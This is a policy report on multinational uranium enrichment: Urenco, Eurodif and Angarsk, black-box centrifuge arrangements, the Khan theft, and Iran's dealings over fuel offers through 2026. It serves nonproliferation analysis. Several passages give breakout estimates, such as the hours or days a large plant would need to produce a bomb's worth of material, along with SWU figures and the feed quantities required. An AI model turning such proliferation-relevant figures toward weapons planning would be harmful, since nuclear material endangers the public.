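A state that relies on a fuel bank remains a customer of countries that enrich uranium, whereas joint ownership would give it a stake in an enrichment plant. Countries have made three main attempts at joint ownership. Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, runs plants in those three countries and in the United States. Eurodif had five national owners and one plant, in France. The International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia gives small shareholdings to countries that buy Russian enrichment. The three differ most in how much of the technology the co-owners can see.

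| | Urenco in Europe | Urenco in the United States | Eurodif | Angarsk centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the plant | British, Dutch and German shareholders, equally | Urenco | Five countries, in proportion to investment | Russia; members own part of a separate company |
| Who runs it | Urenco | Urenco | France | Russia |
| Who has the technology | The three founding countries | The three founding countries | France | Russia |
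| Who gets the product | Customers in many countries | Commercial power plants | The owners, in proportion to their stakes | Members, under purchase contracts |

### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

By the late 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges. The IAEA's 2005 expert group concluded that they joined forces mainly for commercial reasons, because a plant serving only one country would have been secure but too expensive. They also had a political reason, because enrichment on German soil was a sensitive subject. The first German-owned capacity was therefore built at Almelo in the Netherlands, in a plant that the Germans and Dutch owned jointly and an international team ran.

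The British government described the plan to Parliament in December 1969 (Hansard, 1969). One joint company, based in Britain, would own and operate the plants, and another, based in Germany, would design and build them. The plants would start with a total capacity of 350,000 SWU a year, enough to fuel about three large reactors, divided between Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England.

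The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The text, in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), entitles each country to an equal stake, which it can hold itself or through a company it nominates. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the business and decides everything unanimously, so each government has a veto. Nobody may send centrifuge information, license the technology or export the equipment or uranium outside the three countries without the committee's approval. The committee also approves the sites of major plants and any change in ownership, and it can issue binding directives to the companies.

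The treaty also bars the governments from using centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, and from starting new commercial research on them without first offering the work to the joint company. The governments promise not to help any state that lacks nuclear weapons to get them, and to ensure that the joint companies make no weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

In practice the partners kept returning to national programmes. They had meant to develop a single centrifuge design, but each had already spent heavily on its own, and in 1974 they agreed that each could continue with it. They also replaced equal investment in every plant with a rule that the host paid two-thirds, and later 90 percent. Through the late 1970s and the 1980s, according to the expert group, Urenco operated as three national companies, each able to design, make and run centrifuges. The treaty and the committee's veto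 still applied, but each member had its own complete enrichment capability.

Urenco reorganised in 1993, concentrating plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. This division of labour probably limits latency more than joint ownership does. Any member may leave the treaty on a year's notice, and the expert group thought that a country that left could form a national company and keep running the plant on its territory. But it would struggle to make new centrifuges or develop better ones, because its former partners would have some of the necessary factories and staff.

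### Taking the technology to the United States and France

In the early 1990s Urenco and several American utilities applied to build a plant in Louisiana. They eventually abandoned that site, and the plant was built at Eunice, New Mexico, after the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed it in June 2006, according to the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*. The legal basis is an agreement that the three Urenco governments and the United States signed in Washington in 1992. The agreement, published in the German law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, under *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), allows centrifuge technology into the United States for this one plant. Because American law can classify data the plant generates, the agreement also grants Urenco and its governments access to data from Urenco's own machines.

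The Washington agreement limits the plant, its technology and its enriched uranium to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". This caused a dispute about tritium, a gas that increases the yield of American warheads. The US government makes tritium by placing lithium rods in civilian reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, and Urenco had a contract to enrich uranium for some of the utility's reactors. A legal memo for a member of Congress, *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (Garvey 2012), found two defensible readings of the agreement. On the broad reading, it forbids using the enriched uranium to make tritium, because the uranium would then serve a weapons programme. On the narrow reading, the restriction does not extend to tritium, because it covers only the enriched uranium and any plutonium that comes from it.

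The US Department of Energy has consistently held the stricter position that only American uranium enriched with American technology may fuel the reactors that make tritium. Garvey could not tell whether the department considered this a legal duty or a policy. In either case, a multinational agreement appears to have constrained a state that already has nuclear weapons, but the United States therefore needs another source of enriched uranium for its weapons programme, either existing stocks or a national plant.

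France came next, when its nuclear company Areva became half-owner of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes Urenco's centrifuges. Areva wanted centrifuges to replace its old diffusion plant. Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France set the terms in the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in July 2005. The treaty, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), creates a second committee, of four governments, which also decides unanimously. Urenco and Areva share a centrifuge maker but still compete to sell enrichment. Any French plant that uses ETC's machines must stay under IAEA safeguards, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require of France as a nuclear-weapon state.

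A further treaty, signed in Paris in 2011, covers any additional American plants that use the technology (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations*, 2012). Its safeguards provision is weaker than the Cardiff treaty's, since the governments agree only that the plants "should be placed" under safeguards, as far as the existing US agreement with the IAEA allows. Areva had planned a plant in Idaho but never built it. According to Urenco, its plant at Eunice is still the only commercial enrichment plant operating in North America. The environmental group Bellona (2026) reports that Urenco announced a second phase of expansion there in June 2026.

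### The centrifuge maker and the black box

A company can run an enrichment plant without knowing how to make a centrifuge. ETC supplies centrifuges to Urenco and the French nuclear company Orano, the successor to Areva, which use them to enrich uranium. The Treaty of Cardiff requires the governments to ensure that owning shares in ETC gives nobody access to classified information. France's half-share in ETC, held through Orano, therefore gives it no right to learn how the centrifuges work.

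This separation makes black-box operation possible. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a paper for an international disarmament commission, explains how it works. The supplier makes the centrifuges in its own factories and completes their assembly at the plant. An outer casing encloses the sensitive parts, including the rotor, the bearings and the scoops that draw off the gas. The machines need no maintenance, so the operator has no reason to open one. Even someone who saw inside would learn only part of the design, because the manufacturing methods and tolerances are not visible in the finished machine.

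Glaser notes that the operator could still easily work out how fast the rotors spin, how much gas they take in, how well each machine separates it and how much uranium each one holds. The operator can also see most of the cascade design, and its staff become skilled at running cascades over the years. This knowledge would not enable a country to manufacture centrifuges, but it would help a country that already had the machines to rearrange them to make bomb material.

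Nephew and Clawson (2025), in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, write that Americans have no access to the technology at Urenco's US plant. The rules for any later US plants allow some access. Under the Paris treaty, classified information from Europe normally goes first to the US nuclear regulator, and individuals with a security clearance can see it with official approval. A regulator needs some knowledge of a plant to license it. Such access matters little in the United States, but a country without nuclear weapons would also need a regulator, and some of its officials would probably learn things that the black box is meant to hide.

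Glaser considers the approach workable, though the cases up to 2009 were an easy test. Russia had supplied small plants to China on this basis, and ETC was supplying France and the United States. All the recipients were nuclear-weapon states that the supplier trusted. An American-built plant in Saudi Arabia, if the two countries ever agree on one, would be a much harder test.

### Eurodif: several owners and one French plant

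Eurodif's original partners were Belgium, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden, and Sweden sold its 10 percent share to Iran in 1974, according to Nephew and Clawson. Each partner helped pay for a plant at Tricastin in southern France and was entitled to a share of the output in proportion to its contribution. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. France ran the plant and kept the barrier technology to itself. The plant's nominal capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year was enough to fuel about 85 large reactors.

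The IAEA's expert group thought Eurodif a better model for non-proliferation than Urenco because the foreign owners received fuel but no know-how. The host, France, already had nuclear weapons, so there was also no danger that it would seize the plant to build its first bomb. Belgium, Italy and Spain have never built a commercial enrichment plant of their own, but this is weak evidence for the model because they could also buy fuel on the open market and had American protection. Iran did build one, and its officials still cite their quarrel with Eurodif as a reason.

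The financial terms caused trouble for Italy and Iran. Italy had taken 23 percent of the output but then built fewer reactors than planned, so it had to pay for uranium it could not use. It sought to change its terms. Iran had the same problem and eventually recovered most of its investment. France's share grew as a result, and the company became less multinational. The expert group concluded that a shared plant needs as solid an economic case as a national one.

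The co-owners also could not check French technical decisions. When centrifuges made the diffusion plant obsolete, the co-owners could take part in a broad decision to switch, but they had to rely on France's confidential assessment of the risks. An investor with a large stake might find that unacceptable. Urenco's partners did not have this problem because they all knew the technology.

### Angarsk: a share in a centre next to the plant

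Vladimir Putin proposed a network of international fuel centres in January 2006. Russia and Kazakhstan set up the first at Angarsk the following year, and Ukraine and Armenia joined later, according to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*. The centre was meant to provide enrichment without transferring the technology or restricting any country's national programme. An early Russian description reserved membership for countries that had no plans for sensitive technology of their own, but the version Russia sent to the IAEA in 2007 was only "oriented chiefly" towards countries not developing enrichment. Sponsors of the fuel banks softened their terms in much the same way.

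Glaser describes two neighbouring facilities, an enrichment plant that the Russian state owns outright and an international centre that stores and processes enriched uranium. The centre buys enrichment from the plant under a contract that the Russian government guarantees, and does no enrichment itself. Foreign members can together own up to 49 percent of the centre and none of the plant. A Russian company holds the majority of the centre and can make every strategic decision alone.

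Ukraine's payment for its share of the International Uranium Enrichment Center was closer to a membership fee than to an investment in enrichment. It paid 2.6 million rubles, roughly $85,000 at the time, for 10 percent in October 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). Kazakhstan had invested in a different Russian venture with a similar name, the Uranium Enrichment Centre, which owned just over a quarter of a large enrichment plant in the Urals. It sold all but one share of its half of that venture for 6.25 billion rubles, or about $100 million, as World Nuclear News' *Kazakh-Russian enrichment JV completes share sale* reports.

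Kazakhstan kept its stake in Angarsk when it sold its other enrichment stake in 2020, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020). The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium and Nuclear Power in Kazakhstan* gives Kazakhstan's share of Angarsk as 10 percent. Armenia signed an agreement with Russia in 2008 but was still not a shareholder in October 2010. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, lists Armenia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as members in *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015). It is unclear whether Ukraine still formally holds its shares.

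In return, members received access to enrichment and a small equity stake, but no access to the technology. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* reports that Ukraine arranged to buy enrichment through the centre. Russia, the majority owner, later invaded Ukraine, whose minority share offered little protection. Ukraine has been helped more by buying from Urenco than by owning part of the Angarsk centre. Its reactor operator has turned to Urenco since the invasion, according to the Ukrainian News Agency's *Energoatom refuses to purchase uranium concentrate in Russia*. *United Kingdom provides GBP 210 million guarantee* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, reports that in June 2026 Britain confirmed a £210 million loan guarantee to support two years of supplies from Urenco.

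### Peer scrutiny and the Khan theft

The IAEA's experts gave two main reasons to expect that shared plants would limit proliferation. Staff from several countries work side by side, so a government would find it harder to divert uranium without a partner noticing. And a few large plants are easier to inspect than many small ones.

Foreign staff at a shared plant are there every day, so they would probably notice a secret diversion of uranium sooner than visiting inspectors would. But ordinary safeguards are best at detecting diversion from declared plants. The staff have no special way of finding a hidden plant elsewhere in the country, and a host whose engineers have worked with centrifuges is better able to build one.

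Urenco did not reduce the number of enrichment plants, though fewer plants would help inspectors. All three founding countries now have one. Urenco at first avoided building a plant in Germany but later built one at Gronau, so shared ownership may even have made enrichment there politically acceptable. Glaser also points out that the large plants under construction in 2009 were all in nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA can choose which sites to inspect but has little money for inspections.

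The strongest evidence against sharing technology is the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. From 1972 Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and lists of suppliers, and used them to build the enrichment programme behind Pakistan's bomb. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Wood and colleagues' model of an Iranian plant uses centrifuges descended from the designs he brought back.

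Joint ownership was only partly to blame for Khan's theft of centrifuge designs. A purely Dutch programme would also have used Dutch subcontractors, and Khan could have stolen its designs in the same way. But because the Netherlands and Germany were working together, he could also read German papers in the Netherlands. Pakistan's first centrifuge followed a Dutch design and its second a German one. When countries share a technology, its security depends on the least careful partner. The Joint Committee's veto could not prevent the theft because it covers only transfers that companies and governments propose.

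The Khan case is therefore a stronger argument against sharing designs than against sharing a plant. Eurodif's partners never had the barrier technology, and Nephew and Clawson agree that the company did not create this kind of risk. The ETC arrangement brings Urenco closer to Eurodif's model, because fewer people at the plants need to know how a centrifuge works. Khan's theft in the 1970s gave at least four countries a start in centrifuge enrichment, which probably outweighs anything that peer scrutiny at Urenco has prevented, although prevention is hard to observe.

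### If a host seized the plant

The expert group feared that a host might expel the foreign staff and run the plant alone. The legal agreements would then offer little protection, and the danger would depend mainly on the size of the plant.

Multinational plants are large because they have to compete commercially. Urenco originally planned a capacity of 3 million SWU a year for New Mexico, 24 times what one reactor needs. On the ideal figures used earlier, a plant of that size could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about 14 hours from natural uranium, or about three hours from LEU. Nearly all the delay would come from reconfiguring the cascades, which would take days or weeks. The expert group counted economies of scale as an advantage of shared plants, but a larger plant is also more dangerous if seized.

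Black-box operation would not prevent this. It hides the design of the centrifuges, but the host would still have the machines, which run for years without maintenance. The host's operators might already know enough about the cascades to rearrange them. The host could not easily replace broken centrifuges or build a second plant, which would hinder a long weapons programme but hardly affect the production of a first few bombs.

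The remaining barrier is deterrence, since seizing the plant would be an unmistakable public act against every partner, and the host would lose its customers and its supply of new machines. The expert group thought the Urenco arrangement could make a unilateral breakout extremely difficult. That is plausible for a country with a large export business and close allies among its partners. But a government that had already decided to build a bomb would have accepted most of these consequences in advance.

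Nephew and Clawson advise negotiators with Iran to assume that it will one day control any centrifuges on its soil, whoever owns or runs them at first. They add that even American inspectors could not guarantee against a takeover, because the host could take them hostage. The same assumption is sensible for any host without nuclear weapons. A shared plant should then be no larger than a national plant that the other countries would tolerate there, which would remove much of the commercial reason for building it.

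In 2007 Germany proposed to solve the problem by separating the host from the owners. Under its Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project, a country would donate land to the IAEA, which would hold sovereign rights over it. A group of other states would finance a black-box plant there, and none of them would hold a majority share. The host would own no part of the plant and would preferably have no enrichment of its own. Glaser considered the plan one of the less realistic proposals, though a useful precedent for a world preparing to disarm, and it was never built. The IAEA's sovereign rights would have made a seizure more clearly illegal, but the agency has no troops to defend its land. Putting the plant in a country that already has nuclear weapons, as Eurodif and Angarsk did, is safer, but it preserves the division between suppliers and customers that many states resent.

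### A venture among countries that already had centrifuges

Urenco's founders already had centrifuges, large nuclear power programmes and close political ties, so each learned relatively little from sharing the technology that it could not have developed alone. Most of the countries that raise proliferation concerns lack these advantages. They would learn to make centrifuges as full members on Urenco's terms, but membership on Eurodif's or Angarsk's terms would give them little that they could not get from a long-term supply contract.

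The IAEA's expert group reached much the same conclusion. It thought the Urenco model suited partners that had developed their own know-how, and preferred the Eurodif model where most had not. It also expected Eurodif's model to appeal only to countries that were content with a reliable supply of fuel and had little interest in management or advanced technology. Those countries are the least likely to build a national plant.

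Existing suppliers also have little reason to invite newcomers. A new shared plant would need competitive machines from one of the few firms able to make them, and Glaser expected these firms to prefer expanding their own plants to creating a competitor. Urenco's expansion in New Mexico fits that prediction. The alternative is to convert existing national plants to shared ownership, but their owners would give up control and gain little in return.

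Many newer proposals also lack the commercial motive that held Urenco together. Urenco's founders needed large amounts of fuel and could make it more cheaply together. In the Middle East, governments have discussed a regional enrichment consortium as a way out of the dispute with Iran, but Nephew and Clawson found no clear need for another fuel supplier there. The region's nuclear programmes were either too small to need more fuel or already had contracts for it.

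## Iran's responses to fuel guarantees and shared plants

Iran is the hardest test of both fuel guarantees and shared plants. It bought a stake in a multinational plant in the 1970s, and since 2005 it has received repeated offers of fuel or joint ownership while building thousands of its own centrifuges.

### The Eurodif stake

Iran took its 10 percent share of Eurodif in 1974, when the Shah's government was planning a large fleet of reactors. It then lent the company $1 billion, and later another $180 million, in return for a contract for enriched uranium, according to Nephew and Clawson. A tenth of the French plant's nominal capacity was about 1.1 million SWU a year, enough for eight or nine large reactors, but Iran never received any of the uranium.

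Iranian officials say that France withheld the Eurodif uranium under American pressure, and that Iran can therefore never again rely only on foreign suppliers. According to the French account, Iran abandoned the deal first. The revolutionary government that took power in 1979 dropped most of the Shah's reactors and stopped paying Eurodif, and the supply contract had expired by the time it wanted the uranium.

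After long court battles, France agreed to repay the money. Nephew and Clawson date the payment to 1991. They note that France made the decision a week after Georges Besse, who had long run Eurodif, was murdered in November 1986, and write that the killers acknowledged acting at Iran's behest. A French court convicted members of the far-left group Action Directe of the murder, and Iran's role remains disputed.

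Both accounts of the missing uranium are partly right. Iran had no working power reactor until 2011, so no reactor stood idle for lack of Eurodif's fuel. But France held Iran's money for years without delivering anything, while also selling arms to Iraq for its war against Iran. An Iranian official could reasonably conclude that a minority share is worth little once the host country turns hostile.

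### Sending the work or the uranium abroad, 2005 to 2010

Late in 2005 Russia offered Iran a joint venture on Russian soil. Iran would convert its uranium to hexafluoride and send it to a Russian plant. Iran would co-own the plant and receive the fuel, but only Russians would handle the centrifuges, and Iran would not enrich at home. In February 2006 Tehran announced an agreement in principle but insisted on keeping a small research cascade. The United States and its European partners would not accept that, because engineers who can run a small cascade have learned most of what they need to run a large one. In March Iran said the offer was no longer on its agenda, and in April it announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade.

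The next offer concerned the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes. The United States supplied it in 1967 with weapons-grade fuel, and Argentina later converted it to run on uranium enriched to about 20 percent. By 2009 the fuel was running low, and that October the United States, Russia, France and the IAEA proposed a swap. Iran would send abroad 1,200 kilograms of LEU, most of its stock, in one shipment. Russia would enrich it further, France would make it into fuel, and Iran would receive about 120 kilograms of fuel roughly a year later. The reactor uses only 5 to 7 kilograms a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026), so the fuel would have lasted about 20 years.

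The proposal appealed to the United States because it would temporarily leave Iran with too little LEU to make a bomb. Iran's negotiators accepted the outline, but politicians of several factions in Tehran attacked it. They objected mainly that Iran would first give up its uranium, its best bargaining chip, and then wait a year for fuel made by France, a supplier they distrusted. Iran asked to exchange the uranium for fuel simultaneously, in batches, on its own soil. The other side refused because most of the stock would then have stayed in Iran until the fuel was ready. In February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 percent itself.

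Brazil and Turkey tried to rescue the swap. In the Tehran Declaration of May 2010, Iran agreed to deposit 1,200 kilograms of uranium in Turkey, where it would remain Iranian property under IAEA seal. If the fuel did not arrive within a year, Turkey would return the uranium. This answered the Iranian objection fairly well, but in the seven months that had passed, Iran's stock had grown so much that 1,200 kilograms was only about half of it. The declaration also did not require Iran to stop enriching to 20 percent. The United States, Russia and France raised both objections, and in June the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

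Either version of the swap would have left every party, except perhaps Iran, better off than its failure did. If Iran had received the fuel, it might have had no civilian reason to start enriching to 20 percent, which is most of the way to weapons grade.

### A consortium, but in which country?

In 2023 Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, and Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, revived the idea of joint ownership by proposing that Iran and its Arab neighbours enrich uranium together. No government backed their plan until the United States and Iran started negotiating again in the spring of 2025.

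On 11 May 2025 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed an enrichment consortium, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. The members would be Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and possibly the United States. Iran would continue enriching uranium, but only to low levels. Its Arab partners would receive some of the product and keep representatives at the plant permanently. Iran had also suggested an international consortium in 2008, but Western governments showed little interest because the enrichment would have taken place in Iran.

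The United States included a consortium in the written offer it sent on 31 May. Oman had raised the idea with the Americans, who wanted the plant outside Iran, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer*. The offer left the plant's location unclear. Under its other terms, described in Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, Iran would enrich to no more than 3 percent, stop operations at its underground plants, and run its above-ground plants only as much as needed to make reactor fuel. These limits would last for a period still to be negotiated.

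The vagueness about the site was useful for a few days because the United States could have said that a group of countries was enriching uranium and Iran was not, while Iran could have said that enrichment continued on its soil. But the plan would eventually have had to name a site. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran might deserve consideration and that one outside was "certainly doomed to fail". Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks was due.

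Nephew and Clawson, writing that month, thought a plant's location mattered far more than its ownership. Iranian commentators often suggest handing the plants at Natanz or Fordow to international operators. Nephew and Clawson warn that Iran could seize any plant on its soil, including these, so they want negotiators to judge the number and quality of the centrifuges on that basis and give no credit for financial, political or legal restrictions. They apply the same rule to enriched uranium that a consortium might store in Iran before exporting it. They would also bar Iran from receiving advanced centrifuges or foreign technical help, and would not relax IAEA inspections because foreign partners were present.

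Under this rule, a consortium plant in Iran could not be both small enough to be safe and large enough to fuel power stations. On the ideal figures used earlier, partners who wanted a year's warning would have to limit the plant to about 4,800 SWU a year, the work needed for one bomb, and keep no LEU there. That is less than 4 percent of what one large power reactor needs, and roughly the capacity of the 5,000 or so first-generation centrifuges that the 2015 nuclear deal left Iran. A regional plant that fuelled Iran's one power reactor and the four in the United Arab Emirates would need at least 625,000 SWU a year. Once its cascades were rearranged, it could produce enough material for a bomb in about three days.

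Nephew and Clawson may underestimate how much expelling Saudi and Emirati staff would hurt Iran politically, but the partners could not undo a mistake about the plant's size.

### Free fuel and the attack of February 2026

Talks resumed after the strikes of June 2025, with Oman again mediating. The US envoy Steve Witkoff and President Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner met Araghchi in Geneva on 26 February 2026 for the third round. The Arms Control Association lists the American demands as no enrichment, the dismantling of Iran's nuclear facilities and the removal of its enriched uranium gas.

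Witkoff offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors if it stopped enriching uranium, and Iran refused. He told reporters on 3 March that the Iranians had called free fuel "an assault on our dignity", the best-known phrase from the exchange. The length of the proposed halt is less clear. It was ten years according to 香港中通社's *美國能源部長：美願向伊朗供應商用濃縮鈾* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report that relies here on Russia's TASS.

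Iran made its own proposal. The Association had not seen the text but had heard officials describe it. Iran would stop enriching for several years, then resume on a scale that matched the needs of the reactors it planned to build. It would enrich up to 20 percent with a fixed number of advanced centrifuges, accumulate no enriched gas and accept broad IAEA oversight. Araghchi later said Iran had also offered to dilute its 60 percent uranium.

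The danger in this plan depended mostly on which reactors it covered. By the formula used earlier, a year's fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor takes at most about 270 SWU. A plant with that annual capacity, starting from natural uranium, would need about 18 years to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb, compared with about two weeks for a plant sized for a large power reactor. Witkoff said the plan covered the existing research reactor and "a few other research reactors", which suggests a small plant. The Association thought the ten-year building programme was probably too ambitious and the proposal not restrictive enough, but considered it an opening offer.

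Witkoff focused on the 20 percent ceiling, which he opposed, and on his belief that Iran was secretly hoarding uranium as fuel for the research reactor. The Association points out that the IAEA had publicly recorded this fuel, which contained 45.5 kilograms of uranium. A bomb would take about 117 kilograms of 20 percent uranium as feed, so the fuel held roughly two-fifths of what Iran would need, and Iran would first have to convert it from a solid back into gas. Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium, 440.9 kilograms in June 2025, was a much more serious problem.

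Oman's foreign minister reported substantial progress, and the two sides agreed to hold technical talks on 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The Association believes that Trump had probably decided on war by the time the Geneva round ended, and that only Iran's complete surrender to American demands might have prevented it. If so, the details of the fuel offer made little difference to the outcome.

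### Negotiations since the war began

The war shifted the argument from future fuel to the uranium Iran already had. After a ceasefire on 8 April, Trump demanded in May that Iran give up all its highly enriched uranium. 香港中通社 reports that by 9 June the Americans were willing to let Iran dilute the uranium with the IAEA instead of sending it abroad. A week later, the same agency reported in a headline that Trump was allowing Iran to enrich to low levels. On 12 June, Iran's state news agency said that in the final agreement Iran would press for its right to enrich and to keep enriched material, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*.

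Trump signed an initial agreement on 17 June. Under it, Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and could sell its oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two governments left a final settlement on the nuclear programme and sanctions to 60 days of further talks, which ended on 17 August without a deal.

American officials continued to offer fuel. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said in August that the United States had repeatedly proposed supplying enriched uranium for Iranian reactors, and that Iran's programme had never been related to commercial enrichment. In September Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, described an offer to sell Iran uranium for a civilian programme, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Mike Waltz* (2026).

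By then the two sides disagreed even about what to discuss first. In New York that month, Iran offered to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and resume nuclear talks within a week if the United States lifted its naval blockade and its sanctions on Iranian oil, and restored a ceasefire across the region. Trump rejected the offer, and his administration insisted on nuclear concessions (Ravid 2026, *Trump says he rejected the latest Iranian proposal*). Qatar presented a new draft in October, but a senior Iranian official said it contained only unacceptable ideas (Mills and Hafezi 2026, *Iran sees only unacceptable ideas in latest mediation to end war*).

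In early November Iran sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar, on the condition that the United States first meet seven demands, including an end to sanctions, the release of frozen Iranian assets and war reparations, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Neither Reuters nor AP's *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say* (2026) mentions a demand about fuel supply. AP also describes a Qatari plan for a two-day exchange to build trust. On the first day the United States would lift the blockade and release some of the frozen assets, and Iran would admit IAEA inspectors to the bombed sites. On the second day Iran would reopen the strait, and talks about its enriched uranium would follow.

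That stock remained the main obstacle. On 11 November RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran still refused to send it abroad, and ten days later Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) described the talks as stalled over it. Early in December Araghchi said diplomacy was still possible but Iran did not trust the United States. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), he wanted the Americans either to meet the seven demands or to take confidence-building steps that would allow technical discussions of those demands.

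### A weapons option or distrust?

Witkoff called Iran's refusal of free fuel a "tell". On this reading, a government that wanted only electricity and medical isotopes would have accepted the fuel, so Iran must want to keep the option of building a weapon. A fair amount of other evidence supports this. Iran has contracts with Russia's Rosatom to fuel its power plant at Bushehr, and none of its reactors needs uranium enriched to 60 percent. It also had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran also objects to exporting its enriched uranium. According to 香港中通社, Tehran thinks that doing so would leave it more exposed to American or Israeli attack. Reactor fuel does not deter anyone, so the uranium could protect Iran only as a potential weapon or as a bargaining chip.

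The Arms Control Association attributes the refusal to distrust and a claim of sovereignty. Iran regards enrichment as a right under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has consistently rejected any deal that required giving it up. It also had little reason to trust the offer, because Trump had left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying with it and had joined Israel's strikes in June 2025 while talks were under way. American fuel would also have required a 123 agreement, which Congress could have blocked, and Witkoff does not appear to have raised this.

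Iran's record with foreign fuel gives this second reading some support. It has bought fuel from Russia for both Bushehr and the Tehran Research Reactor. Under the 2015 deal, which let it keep some centrifuges, it shipped most of its LEU to Russia. Iran has therefore been willing to import fuel and export uranium, but not to give up enrichment in exchange. US intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, though a state can keep the option open without building one.

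Nephew and Clawson think Iran probably has two motives for enriching uranium domestically. They write that Iranian officials present this as a backup for Russian fuel and also seem to hope to preserve a weapons option. The two attacks on Iran during negotiations would strengthen both motives.

Iran's refusal in February is weak evidence of which motive matters more, because a government with either one would have refused the offer. A better test would be an offer that a merely distrustful government could accept. The United States could deliver several years of finished fuel before Iran stopped enriching, so that Iran would not have to rely on a promise. It could also recognise Iran's right to enrich while Iran suspended enrichment, an idea that American officials considered in May 2025. If Iran refused an offer that included both, a desire for a weapons option would be the much more likely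 explanation.

A government might refuse to send its uranium abroad only because it distrusts the country that would hold it. Diluting the uranium at home under inspection would avoid that problem, so Iran's willingness to do so would be another good test of its motives. Iran's offer in February to dilute its uranium fits the distrust explanation, but carrying out the offer would be stronger evidence. The size of any future plant would also be informative. A few hundred SWU a year would meet the research reactor's needs, so Iran would have to justify anything much larger by pointing to reactors actually under construction.

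Inspectors could provide the most direct evidence of whether Iran's enrichment program is only a backup fuel supply, which would not require secret sites or work on weapon components. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had not satisfactorily answered its questions about several undeclared sites. Since the bombing, inspectors have had even less access to the most important sites. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in August 2026 that routine inspections were continuing at undamaged facilities. He said the IAEA could not claim a right to enter bombed facilities until it had rules for inspecting sites after a military attack.

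## The 2004 US proposal to limit enrichment to existing holders

In February 2004, US President George W. Bush proposed that exporters stop selling enrichment technology to any country that did not already have it. Such a limit does not need the buyer's consent, whereas fuel banks and shared plants depend on persuading countries to accept them, and Iran turned them down. The exporting countries never agreed to the proposal, and in 2011 they adopted a list of conditions for buyers instead.

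### The speech at the National Defense University

Bush spoke in Washington on 11 February 2004, a week after Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling Pakistan's centrifuge technology. The White House transcript, *President Announces New Measures to Counter the Threat of WMD* (2004), describes how Khan's network operated. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts to Pakistani designs, a computer company in Dubai served as a front, and agents on three continents bought the rest. British and American intelligence officers followed one shipment from Malaysia to Dubai and onto a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship on its way to Libya and found centrifuge parts in containers labelled as used machine parts. Libya was already discussing ending its weapons programmes, and in December 2003 it agreed to give them up.

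The fourth of Bush's seven proposals was meant to close what he called a loophole in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that let states make bomb-usable material under cover of a civilian programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which then had 40 members, would refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have "full-scale, functioning" plants. In return, exporters would ensure that states renouncing both technologies could reliably buy reactor fuel at reasonable cost. Under the fifth proposal, only states that had signed the Additional Protocol could import equipment for their civilian nuclear programmes from 2005.

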